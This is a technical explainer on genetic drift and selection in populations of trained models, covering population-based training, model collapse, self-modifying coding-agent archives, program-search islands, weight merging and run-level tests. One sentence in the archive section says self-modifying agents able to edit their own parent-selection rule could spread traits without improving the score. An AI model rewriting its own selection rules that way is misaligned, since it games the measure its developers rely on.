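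The mutation rate at which this happens depends on the population size, N. James and Jain find that it is proportional to 1/N when each mutation is harmful enough for selection to dominate, and to 1/(|s|N²) when drift dominates. Their preliminary simulations fit both results. Smaller populations therefore end up with higher rates of harmful mutation.

The closest equivalent in population-based training is a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, which affects how often training damages a model. Truncation selection among twenty models has little influence on a setting that improves the score by less than about 0.05 standard deviations, so copying can't tune settings much more finely than that.

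The weights are much less affected, because gradient training can add up tiny improvements from many examples without comparing whole models. A short run may also end long before it reaches the barrier, while larger improvements are still available.

### Drift in the training data

A different kind of drift occurs when a model trains on text or images that an earlier model produced. The population that drifts is then the sample of words or examples in the training data, so the number of models doesn't matter. A rare trait has a reasonable chance of taking over a population of twenty models, but in a sample of millions of words, the main effect of drift is that rare forms disappear. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse.

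Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that in the simplest case this process is exactly the Wright-Fisher model. In that case, the language model stores only how often each word occurs. It writes a text of M words by drawing each word independently at those frequencies, and the next model learns the frequencies from that text. As with any neutral trait, a word's chance of eventually filling the whole text equals its starting share. A word that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation.

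If each generation replaces only a random fraction G of the text, a word's chance of filling it stays the same but drift slows down. With the definition of effective population size used here,

Ne = M / (G(2 − G))

which agrees with the earlier formula for populations of candidates that an algorithm replaces a few at a time. A takeover of the whole text would need about 2Ne generations. For the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, with about 4 million words, that is 8 million generations even under full replacement, so takeover by drift has no practical importance.

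Rare words disappear much faster. Riis trained models on the works of Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, and replaced the whole text with the model's output each time. The models predict each word from the two before it. After twelve generations, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's remained. Only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences survived, because a sequence can disappear even when all its words remain.

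When each generation replaced half the text, 81% to 84% of the vocabulary survived. The theorem does not explain such a large difference from full replacement, since replacing half the text should cause three-quarters as much drift. This may be because the experiment kept some of the same original text for several generations, whereas the theorem assumes a new random choice each time. Riis does not claim that modern language models follow these simple dynamics exactly.

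Gilestro tested how closely real networks follow Wright-Fisher sampling. The basic model is similar to Riis's, but the items can stand for facts or skills as well as words. Each new learner trains on a finite sample from its predecessor, sometimes with real data mixed in. When trained this way, two sequence generators, one recurrent and one feedforward, gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than drift predicts.

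Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable setting to the basic model. For the sequence networks, the setting was the rate of mutation toward a fixed distribution, which kept introducing new items, as happens when m is above zero. For the image generator, it was a temperature that made common items even more common. Real learners therefore behaved like Wright-Fisher sampling with a measurable bias, whose direction depended on the type of network.

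Real data can limit drift, and in the basic model the amount matters more than its share of the training set. If each generation trains on R real examples and a much larger sample of model output, variety settles at about 2R/(2R + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the variety, and ten preserve 95%. Variety here means the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, which depends mostly on common items. Preserving a rare skill takes many more real examples. If the skill appears in one real example out of 10,000, then a sample of 10,000 real examples per generation has only a 63% chance of including it.

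The real data also has to cover the right topic. In a simulation with a thousand items in ten topics, a fixed amount of real data about one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7% when the same amount covered all ten.

The image generator needed more real data than the basic model. When each generation trained only on digit images from the previous one, the generator went from producing thirty kinds of handwritten digit to one within fifteen generations. Adding about 10% real digits preserved all thirty kinds, while the basic model needed about 5% real data to preserve 95% of its variety. Gilestro attributes the difference to the generator's bias toward common outputs.

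The sequence networks had the opposite bias, which made the damage harder to measure. They kept producing some rare items but in the wrong proportions, so a count of surviving items understated the damage. Gilestro instead measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the true ones.

Both kinds of drift could occur in one run of population-based training if the models also learn from samples of model output. Adding more models would not bring back a rare skill missing from all their training samples, and larger samples would not prevent one model's descendants from replacing all the others.

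## Archives, subpopulations and merging in evolutionary model search

In population-based training, any trait that training does not change eventually disappears or reaches every member, which is called fixation. Other kinds of evolutionary search remove members by age, keep them forever, divide them into groups or average them into one model. In some of these designs, no new trait can reach fixation, so its spread has to be measured in another way.

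### Removing the oldest member, or keeping the best

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, evolved the architectures of image classifiers, meaning the arrangement of their layers and connections. A child inherits its parent's architecture, usually with one small random change, but learns its weights from scratch. The population has 100 models. In each cycle, the program draws 25 at random, makes a changed copy of the most accurate one, trains and scores this child, and removes the oldest member of the population. Each experiment trained 20,000 models.

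Fixation can happen quickly under this rule. The highest-scoring model has a 22% chance of becoming the parent in any cycle, so a few models produce most of the children. If scores were pure luck, two random models would share an ancestor about 200 cycles back, and one lineage would replace all the others within a few hundred cycles.

A lucky score helps a model only temporarily, though, because every model is removed after 100 cycles however well it scored. Its architecture survives only in descendants that have trained again from scratch, so a harmful feature of the architecture is tested again in every generation.

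The more common version of the algorithm removes the worst of the 25 models instead of the oldest. A model that once scored well by luck can then stay in the population for the whole run and keep producing children. If scores were pure luck, the population would become roughly the luckiest 100 models so far, and by the end of the run a new child would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of joining them. In small-scale comparisons by Real and colleagues, removal by age usually did better. They suspect that it handles noisy scores better, and it also did better in an artificial search problem where noise was the only difficulty.

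Elitism, the practice of always keeping the best member, makes fixation depend on that one model. If the program never measures that model's score again, a trait the model lacks cannot reach fixation until a carrier beats the recorded score. A carrier of a harmful trait can never do this when scores are exact and the models are otherwise equal. But if the best model has the trait, the trait cannot disappear until a model without it beats the recorded score. Population-based training under the 20% rule protects the best model less, because it measures scores again each round and the best model can lose its place.

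Fixation also affects the result less when models are removed by age than it does in population-based training. The algorithm by Real and colleagues returns the most accurate model in its whole history, and that model may lack a trait that every current member has.

### Archives that delete nothing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, went further and kept every working version in an archive. Their system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model with fixed weights to write and edit software. In each step, an agent rewrites part of its own code to make a new agent. The system scores the new agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. A run produced 80 agents, and about half passed that check.

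Every run starts from a single agent, so all later agents can inherit its traits. A trait that appears later can never reach fixation, because the older agents without it stay in the archive, and it can't disappear from the archive either. But the chance that the next parent has the trait can change.

An agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

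and its chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. The trait's share among sampled parents is therefore the combined weight of its carriers divided by the combined weight of all agents. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks has about ten times the weight of one that solves 20%, but after nine children the two are about equal.

Suppose, as a simplification, that all agents in the archive are equally likely to become parents and that carriers' children always inherit the trait. Each new carrier then makes another carrier more likely, a process called Pólya's urn. This share settles at a random value between 0 and 1 that depends mostly on the first few draws. If the trait first appears in one of two agents, every final share is equally likely. If it first appears in one of ten, the average final share is 10%, with a 13% chance of ending above 20% and a 0.2% chance of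 ending above half. The lower weight of agents with many children makes early luck somewhat less important.

Selection against a harmful trait is slow in an archive. If agents with the trait are 5% less likely than others to become parents, a rare trait's share falls by only about 11% while the archive grows from 10 agents to 100. This tenfold growth amounts to only 2.3 generations because old agents continue to reproduce.

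Luck also has a permanent effect on an agent's score. Most agents that passed the first check on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, attempted 60 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points due to chance. Scoring one standard deviation too high raises the agent's weight by about 31%, while a trait that reduces the score by half a point lowers the weight by about 2.5%.

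The archive still seems to be worth having. With it, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, reached only 23.0%. That version is a population of one, where any change that leaves the agent able to edit code takes over at once, however much it lowers the score. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the version without an archive started and ended at 14.0%, while the full system reached 38.0%. A third version kept the archive but always chose the best agent as parent, and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot.

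An archive also keeps versions without an unwanted trait, so a developer who discovers the trait late can go back to one of them. But the search returns the best agent, which can still inherit unwanted traits from its ancestors.

Later systems change how parents are chosen or what an agent may edit. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for whole clades, each made up of an agent and all its descendants. This should reduce the effect of one agent's lucky score, but a trait shared by the whole clade still benefits from the clade's success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems in which agents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot edit the rule for choosing parents. If they could, a trait could raise its own chance of spreading without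 improving the score.

### Program databases

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic test to score them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, say only that its database combines ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, with islands, which are groups that evolve separately. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the details for OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type. Each island has a grid whose cells stand for ranges of features such as complexity. A new program joins its parent's island and goes into the matching cell. If that cell is occupied, the new program replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

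A trait could reach fixation in such a grid only if the program in every cell on every island had it. With an exact test, neutral drift by replacement is impossible, because a program with an equal score never replaces the old one. *GAE* (2026) notes that the combined score of all the cells can never fall.

A harmful trait can still spread in two ways. It can hitchhike with an improvement that outweighs the harm, or it can move into an empty cell, where it has no competitor. Suppose a program contains useless code that makes it longer and slower. If the extra length puts it in another complexity range, it occupies a different cell from its shorter, faster parent, so the parent can't replace it.

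*AgenticEvolve* (2026) combines a grid with an archive that keeps every submitted program, including those that failed. Its islands form a ring. The system occasionally shows the agent on each island some of the best programs from the two neighbouring islands, and the agent decides whether to use any of them. A trait's spread between islands therefore also depends on which program features the agent tends to choose, and these might include features that don't affect the score.

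Developers could use the database to measure what share of sampled parents have a trait. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that each program's entry records its ancestry and links it to its parents.

### What dividing a population does

Drift is stronger in small groups, so a costly trait is more likely to take over a small island than a large one. But Takeo Maruyama showed in 1970 that, under certain conditions, dividing a population into islands doesn't change a trait's chance of fixation in the whole population. Blythe's *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift* summarises the result for conservative migration, where each group takes in as many migrants as it sends out. A mutation, useful or not, is then as likely to take over as it would be in a single mixed population of the same total size.

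For binary tournaments that update one model at a time, the Moran formula depends only on the total number of models and on r, a carrier's odds of beating a non-carrier. Dividing the population into groups makes carriers and non-carriers meet less often, but it doesn't change r. The formula therefore gives the same result with or without groups, as long as any model A draws any model B as often as B draws A.

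### Forty models in one group or four

Suppose one of forty models has a trait, and the models copy one another by binary tournament. They may form a single population, or four groups of ten with one copy between groups every 20 rounds on average. With four groups, the trait usually takes over its own group or disappears before the next copy between groups, so its chance of taking over all forty models can be calculated in two stages, first within a group and then across groups. *Fixation probabilities in network structured meta-populations* uses the same approach for two groups of unequal size.

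The table gives the chances if training neither adds nor removes the trait and scores otherwise differ only by new luck each round.

| Cost in standard deviations | One population: all 40 | Four groups: its own ten | From its own ten to all 40 | Four groups: all 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2.5% | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 17% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

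The more harmful trait has a fair chance of taking over its own group, where drift is strong. It then has to spread to the other groups, where single carriers start again from one in ten, while non-carriers keep arriving in the first group. Selection acts at each step, and the final probability that the trait takes over all the groups is the same as in one undivided population.

A neutral takeover takes much longer when the population is split into groups. In a single population of forty, it takes about 76 rounds. With four groups, each becomes uniform in about 16 rounds, but a takeover of all four then requires nine successful moves between groups on average. Only one copy in ten takes over the group it enters, so this takes about 90 copies, or 1,800 rounds.

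The equal probabilities of eventual fixation are therefore misleading for a run of 200 rounds. If scores were pure luck, the single population would have about a 98% chance of descending entirely from one original model by the end, compared with less than 1% for the four groups. A developer with four groups can compare them and will usually find some without the trait.

Dividing the population also has a disadvantage in a short run. Once each group is uniform, but before the groups have exchanged many copies, the more harmful trait is in about 1.4% of all models on average, compared with 0.13% once a single undivided population is uniform. Selection within groups of ten is too weak to remove the trait as reliably as selection in the single population does, and selection between groups has had little time to act.

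How different the groups stay depends on the number of copies they exchange, not on the group size. Gilestro gives the formula for a large number of groups that each receive m migrants per generation:

F = 1/(2m + 1)

F is the fixation index, which here measures how much variety each group has lost relative to the whole population. If each group receives one copy per round, F is about 33%. In the example, each group receives one copy every 80 rounds, so F is about 98%.

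Experiments on program search also suggest that moderate exchange works best. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared islands in a ring, islands that could all exchange programs, and islands with no exchange. Migration was important for the best results, but too much reduced diversity and made the results worse.

Maruyama's result doesn't fully cover such systems because they don't choose migrants at random. By default, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) has up to 25 programs on five islands and copies each island's best program to neighbouring islands every 25 iterations. A harmful trait rarely spreads this way on its own, but it is copied when the best program has it.

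The result also assumes that only one useful change spreads at a time. According to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, subdivision makes useful mutations interfere with one another more, and earlier work found that this lowers their chance of fixation in clonal populations. A population of models that each learn different skills is probably closer to the case where several useful changes spread at once and interfere with one another.

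Separate groups can also keep a costly trait until it becomes useful. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* studies mutations that help only when combined with a second mutation. Migration must be rare enough for a group with the first mutation to gain the second before migrants from other groups wipe out the first. If traits of trained models often change from harmful to helpful, separate groups would preserve some that a single population would lose.

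### Uneven copying and the loss of whole groups

If some groups send out more copies than they take in, the starting point matters. For a neutral trait, Blythe derives the probability of fixation as

P = Σ χ_i · Q_i

where χ_i is the share of carriers in group i at the start. Q_i is the probability that the common ancestor of the distant future population lives in group i today. With conservative migration, Q_i is just the group's share of all the models.

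Suppose instead that one of the four groups is a leader. Each of the other groups copies from the leader three times as often as the leader copies from the other three combined, and the others don't copy one another. Q is then 75% for the leader and about 8% for each of the others. A neutral trait that starts in one of the leader's ten models has a 7.5% chance of taking over all forty, compared with 0.8% if it starts in one model in another group. If the leader never copied from the other groups, a trait shared by all its models would be certain to take over eventually.

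Uneven networks can also change how strongly selection acts. Blythe cites work showing that some structures make even a slightly useful mutation almost certain to take over. *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations* extends the two-stage calculation to groups in different environments and includes harmful mutations. The equivalent in model search would be islands whose models are evaluated on different tests.

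Wiping out whole groups and restarting them changes a useful mutation's chance of fixation even when the network is symmetric. *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population* (Barton, 1993) shows that random extinction adds drift and lowers this chance. If founders come from many groups, extinction can at most halve it. The reduction can be much larger if each new group starts out uniform.

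In the four-group example, suppose the only exchange between groups is that a random group occasionally loses all its models and restarts with copies of one model from another random group. Once a trait has taken over its own group, it has a 25% chance of spreading to all the others, regardless of its effect on the score. For the trait that lowers the score by 0.1 standard deviations, the chance of taking over all forty models rises from 0.13% to 1.4%. For a trait that raises the score by the same amount, the chance falls from 10.8% to 3.9%. Takeover is also much faster, because each restart fills a whole group with copies of one model. A neutral trait needs nine restarts on average, instead of 90 ordinary copies.

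FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, restarts its islands in a similar way. According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, every four hours it discards all programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then gives each empty island one program, the best from a randomly chosen surviving island. Because the islands to empty are not chosen at random, restarts also select for high scores, but each restarted island begins with all the traits of a single program, including any harmful ones. If the ranking of ten islands were pure luck, all of them would descend from one original island after about eleven restarts, or just under two days.

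### Averaging many copies into one model

Evolution strategies are methods that do without a lasting population. The program makes N copies of a single model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. It then combines the noise from all the copies into one change to the original model and discards the copies. In a simple version, the new weights are

θ′ = θ + (η/(Nσ)) · Σ F_i · ε_i

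where θ stands for the old weights, ε_i is the noise in copy i before scaling, σ is the size of the noise and η is the learning rate. F_i is the copy's score after shifting and rescaling, so that the scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

No copy can take over, because none is kept after the round. A change found in only one of 100 copies enters the next model at a small fraction of its original strength, even if that copy scored best. This also weakens hitchhiking, where the best copy's useless or harmful changes enter along with its useful ones. Unrelated noise in the other copies partly cancels them.

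Drift instead moves the one surviving model at random. If scores are pure luck, each weight moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of η/(σ√N) per round, so using four times as many copies halves the standard deviation. Over many rounds, these small movements can add up to a new habit. The search then has no current model without the habit, although it may have earlier checkpoints.

### Merging as recombination

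Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models. Gilestro compares it to sexual reproduction because a merged model can inherit a different skill from each parent. Merging a rambling model that is good at arithmetic with a concise one that is bad at it could produce a concise model that is good at arithmetic, but it could also introduce rambling into the concise model's lineage.

The simplest merge averages the parents' weights. If only one of N parents has learned something, averaging divides the corresponding weight change by N. That can make a harmful habit too weak to affect behaviour, but it weakens a rare skill equally.

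Gilestro notes that merging models by averaging revives an objection Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. Jenkin argued that if offspring were averages of their parents, a rare useful variant would lose half its strength at every cross. In Gilestro's simplified model, which averages outputs instead of weights, using more parents has no net benefit. With N parents, a rare skill is N times as likely to be in the mixture but has only 1/N of the strength, so its chance of survival is the same as with one random parent.

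To test merging on real networks, Gilestro trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, on top of a fixed language model. Each adapter specialised in list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On easy tasks, merged models with half a billion parameters scored 0.65 overall, against 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. Only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task.

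On harder tasks, the averaged 7-billion-parameter model only matched the best specialist, at 0.41. Routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the right one, scored 0.50. Routing doesn't dilute skills, and it should also keep a harmful trait within the specialist that has it.

Gilestro then followed three lines of 1.5-billion-parameter models for six generations. In each generation, every line learned one new skill from a public dataset, with some old examples included to prevent forgetting. One set of lines never merged, and another merged with a different line every generation. In a third set, a merge could be rejected if the unmerged parent scored at least as well. Each arrangement was run with three random seeds.

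| Arrangement | Final accuracy over six skills |
| --- | --- |
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if it improves the score | 0.792 |
| Merge early, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current line | 0.27 |

Regular merging helped at first, but then accuracy collapsed from 0.65 to 0.27. Allowing merges to be rejected prevented the collapse but gave no lasting advantage over never merging. All lines eventually learned all six skills anyway, so merging could do little in this experiment except speed up learning.

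Other tests suggest that merges fail when the parents have learned to answer the same questions in incompatible ways. Two small image classifiers still merged well after training apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each scored about 0.50 alone because it had forgotten the other's classes, but the averaged network scored 0.955. When language models learned opposite conventions for the same ambiguous questions, however, the merged model scored only 0.02 to 0.16 on them, while each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25. Across 39 pairs of specialists, the parents' disagreement on test questions predicted the damage moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), but the distance between their weights did not. If rambling and stopping early conflict in this way, averaging might damage both habits instead of keeping the better one.

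None of these experiments tracked what happens to a harmful habit when models are merged. They show that merging can separate and combine skills, so it could plausibly do the same with harmful habits.

Evolutionary model merging automates the choice of what to combine. Gilestro cites *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (Akiba et al., 2025) as an example. Its search repeatedly recombines a fixed pool of parent models, using recipes that specify how to combine them. A trait in one parent therefore can't disappear from the pool or spread to the other parents, but it can become more or less common among the merged models. When merged models become parents themselves, the pool can stagnate because its members become more alike.

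Searches over programs also recombine existing programs. FunSearch typically shows its language model two programs from the same island to encourage it to combine their ideas. Flawed code can therefore spread to a lineage that lacked it, and a record that lists only one parent per program would not show the transfer.

In Gilestro's simulations, when skills depended on one another, a single random merge often broke useful combinations, but making many merges and keeping the one that scored best avoided this loss. As with copying, this selection removes a harmful trait only if the test penalises it. A developer who knows about the trait can also test the merged models for it, and may find one that has the wanted skill without the trait.

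## Experiments on population size, and how to test a training run

If drift affects trained models, small populations should end with worse scores than large ones, and their scores should vary more between runs. Experiments on population size have often found both patterns. But small populations also explore less, which would produce the same results even without drift. No published experiment seems to have tracked a single harmful trait through a population of networks.

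### Populations of models

Jaderberg and colleagues compared populations of different sizes on Atari games. With ten agents or fewer, results varied more and were sometimes worse. Twenty to forty agents were enough for strong, consistent gains. Larger populations tended to do even better, though each extra agent helped less. Their explanation is that the method is greedy, so a population with too little diversity can get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

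Drift would produce this pattern. In a population of ten under the 20% rule, whether a trait spreads or disappears depends mostly on chance if it lowers the score by less than about 0.1 standard deviations. With twenty models the limit is about 0.05, and with forty it is 0.026. Small populations should therefore end up with more traits that are slightly harmful, and with different ones in each run.

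Reduced exploration would produce the same pattern. Even without copying, ten agents try fewer starting weights and hyperparameters than forty, so the result depends more on whether one of them happens to be good. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of forty is 2.16 above it and varies less. Jaderberg and colleagues report their results as gains over an equivalent random search, which should remove most of this effect from the averages but not from the spread between runs.

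Lost exploration seems the better explanation. A single nearly neutral trait harms a population of ten by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so drift could explain a visible gap only if many such traits accumulated. Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) also point to exploration in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*. They say ordinary population-based training needs many members because it searches for hyperparameters at random. PB2, one of the variants that use Bayesian optimization instead, finds good settings with a small population. PB2 still copies weights by truncation, so it should do little to reduce drift.

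Newer experiments leave the question open. Xu and colleagues ran their logic-puzzle experiment once with eight language models and once with sixteen. The larger population tried 363 configurations instead of 205, and the best test score from any single evaluation of a model rose from 79.4% to 81.0%. With only one run of each size, we can't tell how much of the gain was luck. Sixteen models also have more chances than eight to produce a lucky high score.

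Their test of copying without changing the hyperparameters is more informative. Copying alone averaged 77.7% from well-tuned settings, about the same as the full method, but 70.1% from poor settings, against 76.4% for the full method. Drift can act in both versions because both copy weights, so the six-point difference must come mainly from the missing search for better settings. Copying also made the models much more alike. With tuned settings and no copying, the model with the best validation score reached 78.0% on the test set and the one with the worst reached 73.0%. With copying alone, they reached 77.8% and 77.5%.

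*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains language models in pairs, in which a teacher proposes problems and a student solves them. Even one pair did better than a single model on most benchmarks. Swings in the contest between teachers and students were clearer with four and eight pairs. The advantage of eight pairs depended on the benchmark, however, and that run stopped after 100 gradient steps.

Doulazmi and colleagues found that simulated robots did much better on the human-body task when the population grew from 16 agents to 32. They suspect that 64 agents did worse on that task because a large population finds a good local optimum sooner and stops exploring. Using 80 agents helped ordinary population-based training greatly on a hopping task but not enough on a walking task.

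*Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) increased its population from eight to sixty-four agents while keeping the total number of simulated environments at 24,576. Performance improved only with a step that regularly removes weak agents. Without it, extra agents did not help on the harder tasks. In *Guiding Evolutionary AutoEncoder Training with Activation-Based Pruning Operators* (2025), populations of ten and twenty had lower and less variable error than smaller ones, but twenty was little better than ten.

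### Digital organisms

Small self-copying computer programs allow a more direct test, because researchers can measure the effect of every mutation that fixes. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) used a system called Avida, in which programs compete for processor time. Programs that evolve the ability to perform certain logic operations get more time and copy themselves sooner. Once the population is full, each new copy overwrites a random member regardless of its fitness, which causes drift.

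In one experiment, researchers evolved 100 populations of programs at each size from 10 to 10,000 for 250,000 generations. Every population started from a program of 15 instructions, and copying sometimes inserted or deleted an instruction. At the end, the researchers traced the fittest program's ancestry and measured the effect of each insertion along it. In populations of fewer than 100, a large fraction of these insertions were slightly harmful. In populations of more than 100, typically none were, and the largest populations usually fixed only beneficial ones.

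This matches the theory of nearly neutral traits, although the definition of "slightly harmful" exaggerates the contrast a little. LaBar and Adami count a mutation as slightly harmful if it reduces fitness by less than 1/N, which is 10% in a population of ten but only 0.01% in a population of 10,000. A mutation that reduced fitness by 1% and fixed in the largest populations would not have counted. Such cases must have been rare, however, since nearly every mutation that fixed there was beneficial.

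The harmful insertions turned out to be useful because they lengthened the programs, which gave later mutations material to work on. Populations of ten ended with a median program length of 35 instructions, almost the same as the 36 in populations of 10,000. They evolved a median of four logic operations, compared with one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000 and none at intermediate sizes. These medians exclude populations that went extinct, including 47 of the 100 populations of ten.

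The advantage of the smallest populations also depended on which mutations were common. It disappeared when LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as frequent as insertions. In a population of models, training between copying steps plays the role of mutation, because it determines which slightly harmful traits arise and can then spread by drift.

In a second study, *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations. The small populations reached a median fitness of 1.85 times their ancestor's, and the large ones 2.05. When the researchers prevented all harmful mutations, the small populations also reached 2.05. In this system, then, harmful mutations explain essentially the whole gap, and a shortage of useful mutations explains little or none of it. Drift is probably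 the main reason harmful mutations held the small populations back, though harmful mutations also waste some of the useful ones that arise beside them.

They then took the most common program from each population and let it evolve in ten new populations of only 50 for 1,000 generations. Programs from large populations lost a median of 6% of their fitness, compared with 1% for programs from small populations. Programs from large populations lost more because more of their possible mutations were slightly harmful, meaning that they reduced fitness by less than 5%. About 31% of all possible single mutations were slightly harmful to a program from a large population, compared with 11% for one from a small population.

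Their explanation is that small populations can't hold on to solutions built from many small improvements, because drift undoes them. They last longer on solutions where most changes do either no damage or a lot. In a simple model with two such solutions, small populations spend most of their time on the robust one, even if its fitness is lower by ε, as long as N is below

N_crit = 1 + ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

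where κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and ε = 5%, the limit is 47 members. A comparison of final scores can therefore understate drift, because a population that has lived with drift for a long time may have settled where it does less damage.

*Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* reaches a different conclusion for populations that shrink as their fitness falls. It finds that mutational meltdown matters less than "mutational drought", in which too few members are left to produce useful mutations. In populations of models, meltdown corresponds to drift and drought to lost exploration, and which matters more depends on the system.

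### Microbes

Laboratory populations show the same dependence on size. *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach* describes populations of ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria, at effective sizes of 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,250. A chemical kept their mutation rate at about one mutation per ten genomes per generation for 450 generations. Fitness levelled off at a value that depended on population size.

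Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, also worked with viruses that infect bacteria. They found that fitness in very small populations fell and then stopped falling, even though drift keeps fixing harmful mutations. The main reason was that the rate of beneficial mutations rose sharply as fitness declined, which fits the stable balance that Goyal and colleagues describe. By analogy, drift in a small population of models should lower the score by only a limited amount.

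Most laboratory work is less relevant to populations of eight or twenty models. According to *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability*, small populations usually end up less fit and more variable, but the "small" populations in these studies still had thousands of individuals or an unclear effective size. Lines of a social amoeba with an effective size of 7.5 are closer in size to a small population of models. *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits* points out that selection still acts in these lines on mutations with effects near 1/7.5, or 13%, so it removes the most harmful mutations even in a tiny population.

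### Telling drift from selection

When every model in a finished run has the same habit, the final models alone don't show whether drift or selection spread it. Repeating the run helps, because drift spreads a trait to every model in some runs and eliminates it in others, while selection pushes in the same direction every time.

Suppose a developer gives a habit to a random half of the models and repeats the run ten times. If the habit is neutral, it has a one in two chance of taking over in each run, and the chance that all ten runs end the same way is 1 in 512. The developer learns much less by starting with a single carrier among twenty models, because even a neutral habit disappears from all ten runs 60% of the time.

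Mixed outcomes don't prove that drift was responsible, because weak selection also lets a trait take over in some runs and disappear in others. Hitchhiking also produces mixed outcomes, because the trait spreads when the best model happens to carry it, and a different model may be best in each run.

Comparing populations only at the end of an experiment can also miss a difference in spread. *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* describes 118 lineages, some put through a large bottleneck at each transfer and others through a small one. The lineages with small bottlenecks diverged from one another faster at first, as drift predicts, but by the end both groups were equally varied.

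Replicates can also reveal many slightly harmful traits at once. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* explains how geneticists keep lines so small that selection hardly acts, then compare the average loss of fitness with the variance between lines. In the simplest version, each line gains harmful mutations at random, k on average, and each mutation lowers fitness by a. The average loss is then k · a and the variance is k · a², so dividing the variance by the average loss gives a. If repeated training runs lost one percentage point on average, with a variance of 0.1, the data would suggest about ten habits, each causing a loss of 0.1 points. Any other source of variation between runs makes the habits look fewer and more harmful than they are.

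Changes in a trait's share, x, during a run give another test, based on the mean and variance in Kimura's derivation. When s is small, its best estimate from one run is

s ≈ (final share − starting share) / Σ x(1 − x)

where the sum runs over all rounds. The standard error is 1/√(Ne · Σ x(1 − x)). With twenty models under the 20% rule, half of them carriers at the start, a run that continues until the trait has fixed or disappeared gives s to within about 0.057. A trait that costs 0.1 standard deviations has an s of −0.056, so one run is far too little to detect it. Sixteen runs reduce the error to about 0.014.

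The path between the two endpoints affects this formula only through the sum, so monitoring a completed run closely adds little evidence of weak selection. The method is most useful for runs that stop early. A run of this kind provides half of its total information in the first 24 rounds.

The estimate needs a value for Ne, which neutral markers can provide. *Immune pressure is key to understanding observed patterns of respiratory virus evolution* simulated a virus whose genome had 85 sites where mutations have no effect and 315 where they can have one. Genetic differences built up at about the neutral rate in populations of 40 and faster in populations of 5,000, a sign that selection was spreading useful mutations in the larger populations.

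Models can have a much simpler marker, such as a unique tag stored beside the weights of each starting model. The program copies the tag with the weights, the tag can't affect the score, and training can't erase it. If chance alone decides anew each round which of twenty models the program copies, two random models should have the same tag about 25% of the time after ten rounds. If the figure is 80%, some models are better in a lasting way, and hitchhiking is likely.

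Tags also show where a habit came from. If all the models with the habit have the same tag, copying probably spread it. If their tags differ, training probably produced it more than once.

### A planted trait

A developer could test the theory directly by giving one model a trait that lowers its score by a known amount. The simplest version starts with twenty copies of the same checkpoint, all with the same fixed hyperparameters, so that no model begins with an advantage. Each copy gets its own tag, which its descendants inherit. The developer picks one tag at random, and the program subtracts a small amount from the score of every model with that tag before each comparison. The other nineteen tags don't affect the score. The run continues until one tag has replaced all the others, and the developer repeats it with new random seeds.

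Because the choice is random, a tag without a deduction has exactly a one-in-twenty chance of winning if all twenty are treated alike. This is true for any copying rule, and however much the models come to differ in skill. If the tag with the deduction wins less often than that, the deduction must be the cause.

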